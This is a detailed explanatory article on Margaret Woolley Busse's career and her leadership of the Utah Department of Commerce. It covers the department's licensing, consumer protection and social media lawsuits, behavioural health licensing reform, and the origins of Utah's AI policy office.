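# Margaret Woolley Busse: career and leadership of the Utah Department of Commerce

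## What the Utah Department of Commerce does and who runs it

Margaret Woolley Busse has led the Utah Department of Commerce, the state's main business regulator, since Governor Spencer Cox appointed her in January 2021. Her title changed from executive director to commissioner on 6 May 2026. The department licenses professions, registers businesses, enforces consumer protection law and oversees securities, real estate and utilities. It also houses the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and Busse co-chairs the task force of Cox's Pro-Human AI Initiative. The Utah Governor's Office's official biography, *Margaret Busse*, still listed her as commissioner in September 2026, and no news of her departure had appeared by early December.

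### Divisions and offices

The Utah Department of Commerce administers the state laws that regulate business activities and occupations "affecting the public interest", according to its governing chapter of the Utah Code, the Utah Legislature's *Department of Commerce*. The legislature's stated reasoning is that business mostly benefits the public but can do enough harm to warrant state intervention, and that any regulation should primarily serve the general public interest.

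The same chapter creates six divisions, and the department also has smaller offices. When Cox, then governor-elect, announced Busse's nomination in December 2020, the department had six divisions and two offices, according to Utah Policy's *Cox/Henderson announce 19 more cabinet/staff members (Part 1)*. It now has eleven units, and all of the growth has been in offices. The divisions are the same as those in the 2020 code, reproduced in Justia's *Creation and functions of department* (2020), except that the licensing division has a new name. The table draws on the Utah Policy list and on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Leadership* page and *Year in Review* (2026), which covers 2025.

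| Unit | In the department in December 2020? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Division of Professional Licensing | Yes, as the Division of Occupational and Professional Licensing | Issues and disciplines occupational licences, from nursing to building contracting |
| Division of Consumer Protection | Yes | Investigates and acts against deceptive business practices |
| Division of Corporations and Commercial Code | Yes | Registers businesses, trademarks and commercial filings and, since January 2025, charities |
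| Division of Real Estate | Yes | Regulates real estate agents, mortgage lending and property appraisal |
| Division of Securities | Yes | Licenses brokers and investment advisers and investigates investment fraud |
| Division of Public Utilities | Yes | Examines utilities' requests for higher rates and argues for the public interest |
| Office of Consumer Services | Yes | Represents households and small businesses in utility cases |
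| Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman | Yes | Gives advisory opinions and training on land use |
| Office of Professional Licensure Review | No, launched July 2022 | Reviews licensing requirements and advises the legislature |
| Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | No, created by a 2024 law | Studies AI and advises the legislature |
| Office of the Homeowners' Association Ombudsman | No, launched September 2025 | Registers homeowners' associations and gives advisory opinions on disputes |

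The Public Service Commission, a separate body, sets utility prices, and the two utility units appear before it as parties. In 2025, for example, Enbridge Gas asked for more than $100 million in increases. The Division of Public Utilities agreed to a settlement that cut the request by about $40 million, and the commission approved the settlement in December.

The department reported 635,247 active licences for 2025. Professional Licensing accounted for 357,898 of them, Securities for 231,467 and Real Estate for 45,882. The department also reported 653,461 registrations, nearly all of them with the Division of Corporations and Commercial Code. Most people in Utah who deal with the department therefore do so to get or renew a licence or registration, and comparatively few deal with it over enforcement.

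### How a licence is required, granted and disciplined

The legislature decides which occupations need a licence and lists most of them in Title 58 of the Utah Code, which the Division of Professional Licensing administers. The Utah Legislature's *Occupational and Professional Licensing Amendments* (2026) sets out the current general rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Under these rules, it is "unlawful conduct" to practise a listed profession without a licence or to knowingly employ an unlicensed person to do the work.

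An applicant pays a fee and shows the division that he or she meets the profession's legal requirements for education, experience or examination results. The division must refuse anyone who does not. For many professions the applicant also supplies fingerprints, which the state's Bureau of Criminal Identification and the FBI check against their records. A conviction does not usually disqualify an applicant automatically. If it is the only ground for refusal, the division must decide case by case whether the crime bears a "substantial relationship" to safe or competent practice, weighing such things as the applicant's age at the time, the years since and any evidence of rehabilitation. A person with a criminal record can also ask for a ruling before completing the other requirements. The division now has 90 days to answer, up from 30.

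Newcomers to the state can use a separate route, licence by endorsement. The division must generally license someone who holds a licence in good standing from another US state, if that licence has a similar scope of practice and the person has at least a year's experience under it. The division may, but does not have to, license someone licensed abroad if it finds that the applicant's training and skills demonstrate competence, or that the other country's requirements were substantially similar to Utah's.

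The division can act against a licensee for unlawful conduct or for "unprofessional conduct", a wider category that applies only to licensees and applicants. Unprofessional conduct includes gross negligence, deceptive practice, work beyond the licensee's competence and abuse of a client. The division can also act when a licensee's illness or drug use threatens the public. It can reprimand the licensee publicly, impose probation or restrictions, or suspend or revoke the licence. In most cases it does not have to prove intent, because the law makes people strictly liable for each violation.

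The procedure is in another part of the code, the Utah Legislature's *Division Administration*. Division investigators look into the licensee's activities, and they can subpoena witnesses and records if the division's director, or someone the director names, finds sufficient need. Some matters end with a warning letter, which does not count as discipline. To go further, the division must reach an agreement with the licensee or open a formal proceeding within four years of receiving the report. It generally cannot discipline anyone for conduct more than ten years old. A contested case then runs as follows:

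1. An administrative law judge, a hearing officer who works for the agency and not for the courts, normally presides. The licensing board for the profession hears the evidence and finds the facts.
2. The board issues a recommended order.
3. The division's director affirms, changes or rejects that order, and must consult the board before changing or rejecting it. If the director takes no action within 20 days, the board's order becomes final.
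4. A licensee who loses can ask the head of the department, or a person the head designates, to review the decision. If the director has overridden the board, the board can also seek review by a two-thirds vote of its members.

Busse, or someone acting for her, handles the final appeal within the department when a nurse or contractor disputes a penalty, but she has no role at the start of the case.

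The division can cite and fine people for unlicensed work without going through this full sequence. Between 13 and 23 October 2026, it checked 326 residential construction sites and issued 49 citations, with more than $91,000 in potential fines, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

### How a consumer complaint becomes a case

In the Division of Consumer Protection, a chief investigator leads the investigators who follow up complaints from the public. The division also audits whole industries without waiting for a complaint. The cases that the Utah Department of Commerce reported for 2025 show the range of outcomes, which depend on what the investigators find.

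A business that has broken a registration or disclosure rule may settle and pay a fine. In December 2025 the division finished an audit of maintenance funding companies, which advance money to people with pending lawsuits. It found more than 600 violations, including failures to register and missing disclosures. Fourteen companies settled for a total of nearly $100,000 in fines, an average of about $7,000 each.

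The division can go to court when consumers have lost large sums. It investigated a seller of automated Amazon storefronts who had promised passive income to more than 200 customers and diverted millions of dollars of their money. The case ended in an agreed court order with a $7.9 million judgment and a permanent ban on selling business opportunities in Utah. The department did not say how much money the customers had recovered.

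Cases against larger companies tend to involve several governments. In September 2025 the division joined a group of states and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, in suing Live Nation and Ticketmaster. The plaintiffs allege that the companies hid mandatory fees until the last stage of checkout.

A complaint about a licensed trade can lead the department to use both of its main powers. In January 2025 the two divisions filed proceedings against a plumbing and heating company that they accuse of deceiving homeowners and exploiting vulnerable adults. They asked for consumer protection remedies (fines and redress for customers) and for revocation of the company's licence.

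When either division holds its own hearing instead of going to court, it must follow the Administrative Procedures Act, the state's general law on agency hearings. The department may employ administrative law judges to conduct these hearings for any of its divisions.

### Where the department's authority stops

The department administers licensing law but cannot change it. If the Office of Professional Licensure Review concludes that a training requirement is too long, it can recommend a shorter one, but only the legislature can enact it. The divisions do make rules that fill in the details of statutes, under a separate state law on rulemaking.

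The legislature also tightly controls the department's money. The department's fees go into a restricted account, the Commerce Service Account, and the department needs legislative approval to charge a fee or spend from the account. At the end of each fiscal year, any uncommitted balance above $1 million moves to the state's General Fund, so the department cannot build up a large reserve by charging more than it needs. The Utah Legislature's *Department of Commerce Amendments* (2026) loosened this control slightly from 6 May 2026 by creating a second fund, which receives money from sales of business filing data and lists of licensees. The department can use this fund for technology, public education and some staff training.

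Licensing boards have considerable influence over individual cases, as the hearing procedure shows. Under the board provisions reproduced in utahlexgraph's *Division of Professional Licensing Act*, the head of the department appoints each member, subject to confirmation by the governor. The head must consider recommendations from the profession but does not have to follow them. A standard board has four practitioners of the profession and one member of the public, who serve four-year terms and no more than two in a row. Practitioners therefore have a majority when a board judges their colleagues, and the main check on that majority is the director's power to change the board's order.

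The commissioner does not direct the attorney general, who is elected separately, but the two offices usually act together in big consumer cases. In October 2026 the department announced four multistate actions that named both offices: settlements with General Motors and Snap Finance, a lawsuit against Dollar General, and a filing on child safety in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, an AI companion service. The department cannot impose criminal punishment. Its Division of Securities can investigate fraud and refer its findings, but prosecutors bring the charges and a court passes sentence. Routine inspections rarely lead to such referrals. Of the 374 examinations of securities firms that the division closed over twelve months, 356 needed no further action and one led to a criminal referral.

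### The post and its title

Section 13-1-3 of the Utah Code puts the department under the "supervision, direction, and control" of its head. The governor appoints the head with the advice and consent of the state Senate, can dismiss them at any time, and decides their salary within a range the legislature sets. According to Justia's *Executive director* (2025), this wording took effect on 12 May 2020, so it was already in force when Busse took the post.

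The department head has authority over policy and management in every division, appoints the division directors with the governor's approval, and sets their pay. But at least one director, the head of Professional Licensing, serves at the governor's pleasure rather than the department head's. Some directors also took office long before the present administration. Mark Steinagel, for example, has run Professional Licensing since June 2009, under three governors.

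Busse's post was called executive director for her first five years. H.B. 384, the Utah Legislature's *Executive Branch Agency Amendments* (2026), changed the title to commissioner from 6 May 2026. The bill is mostly about accounting and payroll in another department, but its last substantive section gave the new title to Busse and 12 other appointees of the governor. Twelve of the 13 had been executive directors, including the heads of Corrections, Transportation and Health and Human Services, and one had been a director. The head of Public Safety already used the title. The section did not change the appointees' duties, pay or authority.

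The legislature made the change in one overriding section and did not rewrite each department's own statute, so the licensing definitions in force since 1 July 2026 still refer to the "executive director" of the Department of Commerce. Official web pages have also been inconsistent. The department's leadership page still had the old title in June 2026, but Busse signed as commissioner in the letter introducing its 2026–2031 strategic plan, which is on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Plans and Reports* page. According to her biography on the governor's website, Cox appointed her in January 2021 "to serve as Commissioner", although the job he announced for her in December 2020 was executive director.

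## Education, earlier career and appointment

When Cox announced Busse's nomination in December 2020, his office included a biography that is more detailed than either of her current official ones. It is the best single source on her degrees and earlier jobs, though it gives few dates.

### Degrees

Busse grew up in Holladay, near Salt Lake City, and graduated from Olympus High School. According to that biography, in the Office of the Lt. Governor's *Gov.-elect Cox and Lt. Gov.-elect Henderson announce additional cabinet and senior staff* (2020), she has three degrees:

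- a bachelor's degree in public policy and economics from Brigham Young University (BYU), a private university in Provo, Utah, awarded cum laude and with university honours
- a master's degree in public policy, also from BYU
- an MBA from Harvard.

Most other accounts are shorter but consistent with this one. Utah Policy listed one bachelor's degree and two master's degrees without naming the universities. The Utah Governor's Office now credits her with a Harvard MBA and "degrees in public policy and economics" from BYU, which could mean one BYU degree or two. BallotReady's *Margaret W. Busse*, a profile from her 2018 campaign for the Massachusetts Senate, lists the MBA and the same two BYU subjects but does not mention a BYU master's.

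A 2024 profile in Utah Business differs from the other sources, calling her "a Harvard University graduate with a master's degree in public policy". That description is accurate for someone with a Harvard MBA and a BYU master's in public policy, though most readers would conclude that the policy degree came from Harvard. The writer probably combined the two facts. The profile then places "social impact roles" at the US Treasury, whereas the 2020 biography connects that kind of work with Harvard and with nonprofit consulting.

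The public policy master's therefore much more likely came from BYU. Only the 2020 biography matches each degree to a university. Still, all of this evidence comes from biographies and press profiles, not from university records, and none of it dates the degrees.

### The Treasury, Bridgespan and a career break

Town minutes and press reports supply some of the dates that Busse's biographies omit. The entries marked "probably" are inferences.

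| Post or period | Dates |
|---|---|
| US Treasury, Presidential Management Fellow | No dates given; probably before about 2004 |
| Bridgespan Group, strategy consultant | No dates given; probably before about 2004 |
| Career break | 13 years, probably from about 2003 or 2004 |
| Acton 2020 master plan committee, chair | No dates given; she spoke about its work in May 2015 |
| Acton Finance Committee, clerk, then vice-chair, then chair | Clerk before 26 May 2015; chair from May 2016 until at least 25 October 2016 |
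| Harvard Business School, associate director | In post by October 2017; had left by December 2020 |
| Republican candidate for the Massachusetts Senate | October 2017 to the 2018 general election |
| BYU, adjunct teacher | In post in December 2020; no start date given |

Busse spent several years at the U.S. Treasury, according to the Office of the Lt. Governor. BallotReady lists her position there as Presidential Management Fellow. That fellowship recruited people with recent graduate degrees into federal service, so she probably joined the Treasury soon after earning one of her two master's degrees.

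Busse was a strategy consultant to nonprofit organisations at the Bridgespan Group, though it is unclear whether she worked there before or after her time at the Treasury. Jeff Shumway, who has directed Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review since its launch, also worked at Bridgespan and at another firm, Social Finance, advising nonprofits, philanthropies and government agencies, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

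She then stopped paid work for 13 years to raise her children, she told TechBuzz News in *From Harvard to Holladay*. She volunteered in local government during those years. She rejected the assumption that people who step away from work become less qualified, saying, "I think I grew as a leader during that time."

According to the interview, Busse's break from paid work came "between Harvard and state leadership", but it cannot have lasted until she joined the state government in 2021, because she had a job at Harvard Business School by October 2017. In the 2020 biography, her work in Acton comes before that job, and she was still chairing the town's Finance Committee in late October 2016. If that order is right, she started at Harvard between late October 2016 and October 2017. A 13-year break would then have begun around 2003 or 2004, after her work at the Treasury and Bridgespan. This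 assumes that the Harvard job was her first paid work after the break and that the break lasted exactly 13 years.

### Local government in Acton

Acton is a town outside Boston. Like many Massachusetts towns, it has a town meeting, where residents vote on the budget and other local business. A finance committee studies the proposals beforehand and advises the voters.

The Town of Boxborough's *Finance Committee* describes how a finance committee works in a town bordering Acton. The town moderator, who presides over the town meeting, appoints five to nine members for three-year terms. The committee considers every item on the meeting's agenda and prints a recommendation on each. Acton's rules may differ in detail, but its committee was similar in size, with nine full members in May 2016.

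The earliest minutes that show Busse on the committee, the Town of Acton's *Finance Committee* (2015), are from 26 May 2015. At that meeting she moved from clerk to vice-chair after another member, Bob Evans, nominated her. She then nominated her successor as clerk, whom the committee chose unanimously after a rival candidate withdrew.

Most of the recorded discussion that evening was about the school district's finances. The district's finance director reported a revenue shortfall of $112,000 and special education costs above budget. A one-time payment of around $400,000 from a special education collaborative had kept that part of the budget out of deficit.

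Busse asked whether the district had to keep a minimum amount in its reserve fund, and the finance director said it did not. Busse pointed out that the district's deficit would have been $450,000 larger without the one-time payment, and asked why the district had not budgeted more for special education. The finance director replied that she had not built the budget. Busse also asked about efforts to get help from state legislators with special education costs.

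Busse was still vice-chair of the Finance Committee on 10 May 2016, according to the Town of Acton's *Finance Committee Meeting Minutes* (2016). She was chair by 24 May, the date of the next available minutes.

Three later sets of minutes show what she did in that role:

- On 28 June she took the committee through its charter, including the state rules behind it, as the Town of Acton recorded.
- On 27 September the committee worked to finish a policy on reserves. The Town of Acton's minutes show members considering whether a 5% ceiling should apply to the town budget alone or to the town and school budgets together.
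- On 25 October the committee heard a report comparing Acton with similar communities, according to the Town of Acton.

Neither these minutes nor her biographies give the date she joined or left the committee. She was already clerk on 26 May 2015, so she must have joined before then, and she served until at least 25 October 2016.

Busse also chaired the Acton 2020 committee, which worked on the town's master plan. At the May 2015 finance meeting, she told colleagues that the committee had discussed the town's land use and economic development director and written to the Board of Selectmen, the town's elected executive.

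### Harvard Business School and the 2018 Senate campaign

By October 2017, Busse was the associate director in charge of alumni engagement at Harvard Business School's Social Enterprise Initiative, according to *The Harvard Crimson* (Engelmayer and Halper, 2017). The initiative trains and supports people who apply business methods to social problems (Harvard Business School, 2019). The 2020 biography lists the future of the workforce, economic opportunity and better education among the issues she worked on there.

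The *Crimson* reported on her decision to run for the Massachusetts Senate as a Republican against James Eldridge, the Democrat who had represented the Middlesex and Worcester district since 2009. Busse said that she wanted to rise above partisanship, and named jobs, public schools and "vibrant communities" as her priorities. She said that chairing the Finance Committee had prepared her for the Senate, and cited the state's Republican governor, Charlie Baker, as her model for governing. She had not decided whether to leave Harvard if she won.

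Any Republican faced poor odds, since Democrats held 34 of the 40 Senate seats when she announced. In 2016, fewer than a third of the state's 200 legislative districts had a contested election. Massachusetts Election Statistics' *Margaret W. Busse (R)* shows that she had no opponent in the Republican primary and that Eldridge won the general election with 65% of the vote against her and one other candidate. The Boston public broadcaster WGBH named her one of six women to watch in Massachusetts politics, according to her 2020 biography.

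By December 2020 she had left Harvard Business School and was working in Utah again, teaching part-time in BYU's political science department and advising two Utah nonprofits and "a gubernatorial campaign". The biography does not name the candidate, so it does not show whether she had worked for Cox before he chose her.

### Nomination, confirmation and first weeks

Cox announced the nomination on 21 December 2020, two weeks before he took office. It was one of 19 appointments that day. He kept seven department heads, filled four posts that did not need Senate approval, and nominated eight people to lead departments, including two who were already running theirs as interim heads.

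Busse was the only one of those eight who did not hold a government post at the time. Four were local elected officials (two mayors, a sheriff and a county executive) and three already worked for the state. Her biographies list no earlier job running a regulator. She later told Utah Business that she grew up in a household where "regulation was a four-letter word", but that she had come to think good rules could create economic opportunity.

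KSL's *Gov.-elect Cox taps local officials from across Utah for cabinet roles* reported that Busse was replacing Chris Parker. Parker, a lawyer, had advised legislative committees on utilities and other subjects from 2004 and became director of the Division of Public Utilities in January 2011. The Utah Department of Commerce lists him as its executive director in 2020 but does not give the months. In January 2021 he became director of the utilities division again, this time under Busse, and he still held that post in 2026.

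The official biographies date Busse's appointment to January 2021 but don't give the day. The earliest likely date is 4 January, when Cox was due to be sworn in.

Her appointment also needed the Senate's consent. Under a rule that took effect on 1 October 2020, less than three months before her nomination, the Senate had to hold a confirmation hearing for anyone nominated as executive director of a department, according to section 67-1-2 of the Utah Code on Justia. The Senate almost certainly confirmed her, since she has held the post for nearly six years, but neither the official biographies nor the news reports of her nomination give a date or a vote for the confirmation.

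On 24 February 2021, Busse announced that Jason Sterzer would run the Division of Securities and Leigh Veillette the Division of Corporations and Commercial Code, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces Appointment of Two New Division Directors* (2021). Busse said that the department needed "seasoned leaders to keep pace with our dynamic economy". Veillette had been an investigator and then an analyst in the department's Division of Consumer Protection. In April 2024 she moved to the Division of Real Estate as its director.

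## Licensing and consumer protection since 2021

### Executive Order 2021-01 and the department's response

Busse's first large task came from Governor Cox's order on occupational licences. Cox and his lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, signed it on 4 January 2021 as their first official action, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Inauguration 2021* (2021). Cox gave the example of a woman who sued the state in 2011 because it required a licence to braid hair, and won in federal court.

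The order, Cox's *Requiring a Review of All Regulated Occupations and Professions* (2021), gave each state agency that regulates an occupation until 30 June to identify rules it could drop or relax without endangering the public, and to send recommendations to the governor's office. The order itself did not change any licence.

Busse issued the department's response on 25 June, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The response listed several rules, statutes and licences that the state could change or abolish, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *Gov. Cox proposes occupational licensure review process* (2021). They included the "moral character" requirements in licensing law, which the department called "over expansive", Deseret News' *Are Utah licensing laws unfair?* reported. For example, someone with a felony drug conviction had to wait at least five years to become a cosmetologist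 or massage therapist, and someone with a misdemeanour three.

The department also wanted a permanent system of review. Its staff made the case for one to a legislative committee on 16 June, in the Utah Legislature's *Proposal for Systematic Licensure Review Process* (2021). According to the proposal, fewer than 5% of American workers needed a licence in 1950, but nearly 30% did by 2008. Utah law already called for a review of every profession once a decade, but these reviews did not happen regularly. Proposals for new licences did not get thorough scrutiny either, for lack of resources or interest. Lawmakers instead changed licensing rules piecemeal each year, which frustrated nearly everyone the department consulted.

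### The Office of Professional Licensure Review

The legislature adopted the idea in S.B. 16 of 2022, and the Office of Professional Licensure Review opened that July. The 2021 proposal had placed the office in the Department of Commerce but outside the division that issues licences, with its director reporting to Busse. Fee income that the department regularly left unspent was to fund the office, so licence fees would not have to rise.

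Busse argued in The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) that excessive licensing requirements keep qualified people out of work and raise prices, and that some requirements outlive their purpose. She gave the example of a once-common state rule requiring doctors to see patients in person, which telehealth had made obsolete.

The office must review each licensed occupation at least once every ten years, whichever state agency issues the licence. It also examines proposals for new licences and answers legislators' questions, according to the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review's *About OPLR*. It applies these main tests:

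- how much harm the public could suffer, physically or financially
- how far the licence restricts access to services and entry to the work
- what other states do, and whether a lighter rule would be feasible
- how a change would affect workers' mobility between states and, in health care, payment by insurers.

Each year the office gives legislators a list of its planned reviews. In October 2022 the Business and Labor Interim Committee unanimously approved the office's plan to start with mental and behavioural health (Shelton, 2022, *Look at licensing reform to ease Utah's mental health crisis*). Later reviews have covered occupations including massage therapy and building inspection.

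The office is part of the department and reports to its head, and Busse wrote the foreword to its first major review. It calls itself independent, which better describes its relationship to the licensed professions and the licensing division than to the department's leadership.

### Behavioural health licensing

That first review, the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review's *2023 Periodic Review* (2024), covered therapists, addiction counsellors, psychologists and related occupations. The office surveyed about 4,000 workers, held 12 focus groups and more than 100 interviews, and compared licensing laws across the country. It then shared draft recommendations with more than 200 people in the field before finalizing them.

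It estimated that as many as 515,000 people in Utah needed behavioural health care and were not getting it. Of these, 210,000 reported an unmet need themselves. The higher figure also includes people who meet a clinical definition of need but may not be looking for care.

The evidence on safety was weaker. The state received about 370 complaints a year against behavioural health licensees and substantiated about 120. Between 2010 and 2022, 360 Utah licensees had a report in a national database of malpractice and discipline, and 44% of them had more than one, compared with a median of 25% among states. The office concluded only that Utah "may have" a safety problem, because the data were so limited.

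The review also found that the behavioural health workforce was top-heavy. Workers with less than a graduate degree, who support more senior clinicians, made up about 27% of licensed behavioural health workers but 67% of those in physical health, according to *Behavioral Health Workforce Data-Driven Policymaking*, a case study by NASHP, a national health policy organisation. A psychology degree gave graduates no advantage in qualifying for any Utah behavioural health licence. NASHP presents the review as a model for other states, but it used the office's data and thanked the office's staff for their contributions, so the case study is not an independent check on the findings.

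#### What S.B. 26 changed

Legislators turned many of the recommendations into S.B. 26, the Behavioral Health Licensing Amendments. The Senate passed it 26–0 and the House 70–0, according to FastDemocracy's *S.B. 26 Behavioral Health Licensing Amendments* (2024), and Cox signed it on 19 March 2024.

Before the change, most new therapists had to pass a national clinical exam and complete a long period of supervised work after their master's degree. Some of that work could be general experience with little bearing on how well they treated clients. The office recommended dropping the general hours and requiring more time with clients and supervisors.

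The new law only partly does this. Clinical social workers, marriage and family therapists, mental health counsellors and master addiction counsellors must complete 3,000 hours of supervised work, according to the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review's *SB26 (2024) Explainer* (2024). The total stayed at 3,000 to satisfy federal rules on which therapists can bill Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for older people. At least 1,200 of those hours must be direct client care, so an applicant can still spend more than half of the time on other duties. Applicants must also meet a supervisor for 100 hours, including 25 hours in which someone observes their sessions, live or recorded, and discusses them afterwards.

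An applicant who has failed the exam once can now qualify without passing it by completing another 500 hours of client care, including 25 hours with a supervisor, and providing two letters of recommendation. Jeff Shumway, the office's director, told Utah Business that exams do not make therapists safer and that supervised practice has a better record of improving patient outcomes. The office also pointed to a 2023 law that removed the exam for two lower grades of social worker, after which the state issued substantially more licences. The increase is evidence that exams limit entry, but it is little help in judging the quality of care.

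The law also created four credentials:

| Credential | Main requirements | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural health technician | A one-year certificate, or an associate's degree in a relevant field | Keep records, gather intake information and run education or support groups |
| Behavioural health coach | A bachelor's degree and nine credit hours of applied skills, or an associate's degree, the same nine hours and two years' relevant work | Coordinate care and deliver some structured treatments for mild to moderate conditions |
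| Master addiction counsellor | A graduate degree with addiction training and the therapist requirements above, or national certification | Provide therapy for addiction and supervise other addiction counsellors |
| Prescribing psychologist | A Utah psychologist's licence, a master's in clinical psychopharmacology, an exam and 4,000 hours of supervised prescribing | Prescribe SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but no controlled substances |

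Technicians and coaches work under a therapist's general supervision and cannot provide therapy themselves. Under the Utah Code's *Behavioral Health Coach and Technician Licensing Act* (2024), anyone can do a technician's work without a certificate, but only a certified person can use the title.

The law requires therapists to have a criminal background check and lets the division use an FBI service that reports later offences. It also reduced regulation by repealing the separate licence for vocational rehabilitation counsellors, which about 200 people held.

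#### Objections and results

The professions' main documented complaint was about losing their own licensing boards. The office proposed a single policy board for the whole field, with more seats for representatives of patients and the wider public. Shumway told Utah Business that the industry "doesn't love that" because each profession prefers to keep its own board. He said licensing exists for the public, which had little representation on the old boards. Busse added that legislators had previously heard "only ever" one perspective. This account of the objection comes from the department, not the professions. Utah Business reported that industry leaders were mostly supportive, which is consistent with the unanimous votes. The law created the combined board.

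It is still unclear how many workers the reform has added. Busse's biography on the Utah Department of Commerce website describes it as a way to "dramatically increase" the workforce but gives no figures. Anyone who began supervised work before 1 May 2024 could use the old rules until 1 January 2027, so the first two and a half years are a poor test of the new rules.

The best outside evidence is *A Performance Audit of Utah's Behavioral Health Workforce* (2025), which the Utah Office of the Legislative Auditor General published about a year after Cox signed the bill. According to the audit, 27 of Utah's 29 counties were still officially short of mental health providers, and the state needed 8,000 more. The auditors took the 8,000 figure from the licensure review office and chose not to recalculate it, so it does not measure any change since the law. For comparison, the occupations in that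 office's review had about 17,900 active licences and certifications. The auditors also criticised the state for not finding out which of its nearly 50 recent legislative workforce measures were effective.

Other findings suggest that licensing can solve only part of the problem. Nearly two-thirds of residents have private insurance for behavioural health, but only a quarter of surveyed providers accept it. Utah ranked 15th among the states for the availability of mental health workers but 46th for adult mental health. Graduate programmes can also be a "bottleneck", according to a report cited in KSL's *Utah's higher education reinvestment could help address mental health shortage, Schultz says*, and an easier route from a master's degree to a licence does not help people who cannot get a place on the degree. Busse acknowledged this limit in her foreword to the 2024 review, describing the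 recommendations as "a few of many important solutions".

### Fees and foreign-trained professionals

Busse "has reduced regulatory fees", according to her biography from the Utah Governor's Office. Neither of her official biographies specifies which fees, when or by how much, so it is unclear how much licensees have saved. The claim is plausible, since the department was regularly leaving fee income unspent in 2021.

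The department's biography describes Busse as leading efforts to create simpler routes for immigrants and refugees to work at the level they trained for. The newer biography on the governor's website says she has streamlined those routes. Some people licensed abroad can now get a licence by endorsement, but neither biography gives the number who have benefited.

### The "Knights of Scamalot" campaign

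The department also tries to prevent fraud through public education. Its best-known effort, the "Knights of Scamalot" campaign, had drawn millions of views by 2024, according to Utah Business. "We can't regulate and enforce our way out of everything. We have to educate," Busse told the magazine. The view count measures the campaign's reach, not whether fewer people lost money.

### Lawsuits against TikTok, Meta and Snap

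Utah has filed four lawsuits that accuse social media companies of harming children. The Division of Consumer Protection investigates and brings the cases, and the attorney general's office represents it in court. The division's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) in the Snap case names the division and the State of Utah as plaintiffs. Katherine Hass, the division's director, led the work on the Meta case with two of her staff, according to Iron County Today's *Sweeping Child-Safety Reforms on Instagram and Facebook with Independent Oversight*. A private law firm, Edelson (2026), also represented Utah in that case. Busse oversees the division and has publicly announced and defended the suits, but she did not run them day to day.

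| Company | Filed | Main claim | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | October 2023 | Its addictive algorithms break the Utah Consumer Sales Practices Act | Pending in state court, August 2026 |
| Meta | 24 October 2023 | Instagram and Facebook harm children, in breach of the same act | Settled on 26 August 2026, subject to court approval |
| TikTok | June 2024 | It profited from live-streaming features that enabled the sexual exploitation of minors | Pending in state court, August 2026 |
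| Snap | 30 June 2025 | Snapchat has addictive features, facilitates drug sales and sextortion, and shares data in breach of the Utah Consumer Privacy Act | Pending in state court, August 2026 |

#### The Meta settlement

When 33 states sued Meta together in federal court in October 2023, Utah filed its own case in state court. A trial was due in Salt Lake City in November 2026, but the judge cancelled all hearings within hours of Meta's settlement with the state, according to FOX 13 News' *Meta settles social media lawsuit with Utah, other states*.

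Meta agreed to pay $12.2 billion to the participating states and territories. Utah expects $212 million over ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *What Utah will get from massive settlement over social media addiction claims* (2026). Its share could reach $301 million if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms. Some states announced a larger total, including Colorado, whose Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026) gives "over $17 billion", but the extra money depends on those three companies accepting.

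Meta must also change how its apps work for teenagers. The changes include age checks with annual outside audits, a default limit of two hours a day, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications during school hours (TechBuzz News, 2026). Busse told KSL that most of the changes would take effect in about six months (*What Meta settlement actually changes for Utah kids*).

Utah's approaching trial probably added to the pressure on Meta to settle, but there is no way to tell how much. TechBuzz News's claim that Utah's small team built the leverage that forced the settlement is hard to support. The agreement covers 47 states, including most of those that sued together in federal court, so Utah's separate case did not lead to a separate deal. Meta had also just lost jury trials in New Mexico and California, where it faced damages of $375 million and $4.2 million in March 2026, according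 to KSL's *Gov. Cox*.

#### Snap's objection and the 2024 social media law

Snap sued the attorney general and Hass in federal court on 19 June 2025, after Utah had sent the company a letter alleging violations (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025). Utah filed its state case 11 days later.

Snap accused the state of using the lawsuit to get around a ruling on an earlier law, News From The States reported. In 2024 Utah passed the Minor Protection in Social Media Act, which required platforms to verify users' ages. A federal judge put the act on hold that year because it likely violated the First Amendment.

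Utah has publicly answered that the case is about accountability for harm to children. Its claims rest on general consumer protection and privacy laws, which the 2024 ruling did not block. But Snap's objection has some force, because Utah also alleges that Snapchat does not check ages adequately, according to KSL's *Utah sues Snapchat for 'deceptive,' addictive features, saying the app harms children*. A court order to verify ages could raise the same free speech question.

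The federal court has not settled that question. On 24 March 2026, Judge Jill Parrish dismissed Snap's suit because the suit risked interfering with the state's enforcement case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). Utah can therefore continue its case in state court, where it seeks penalties, restitution and an order that Snap obey the law.

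Busse's biographies credit her with the lawsuits and with helping to write social media legislation. The lawsuits have produced more so far, since the Meta settlement includes the kind of age checks that the state could not impose through its 2024 law. Busse said "We haven't really solved the social media problem" in KSL's *The trust factor*, before that settlement.

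## How AI policy came to the department

### The 2023 task force

In June 2023, Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss started the work that became Utah's AI policy by assembling a task force of legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academics and state officials, including Busse (TechBuzz News, 2024). The group consulted AI experts from Utah and elsewhere and settled on three goals: to foster innovation, to protect citizens, and to "observe and learn".

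Cox gave his reasons for a new approach in July 2024, after the law had passed. As a legislator and then lieutenant governor, he had seen technology companies run into rules that were sometimes 40 or 50 years old, while the legislature met for only 45 days a year, according to TownLift's *Utah launches 'first-in-the-nation' Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). He also argued that society takes at least a decade to absorb a new technology, citing social media as an example. The accounts of the task force don't suggest that he asked for it, so the idea probably came from the legislature and won his support.

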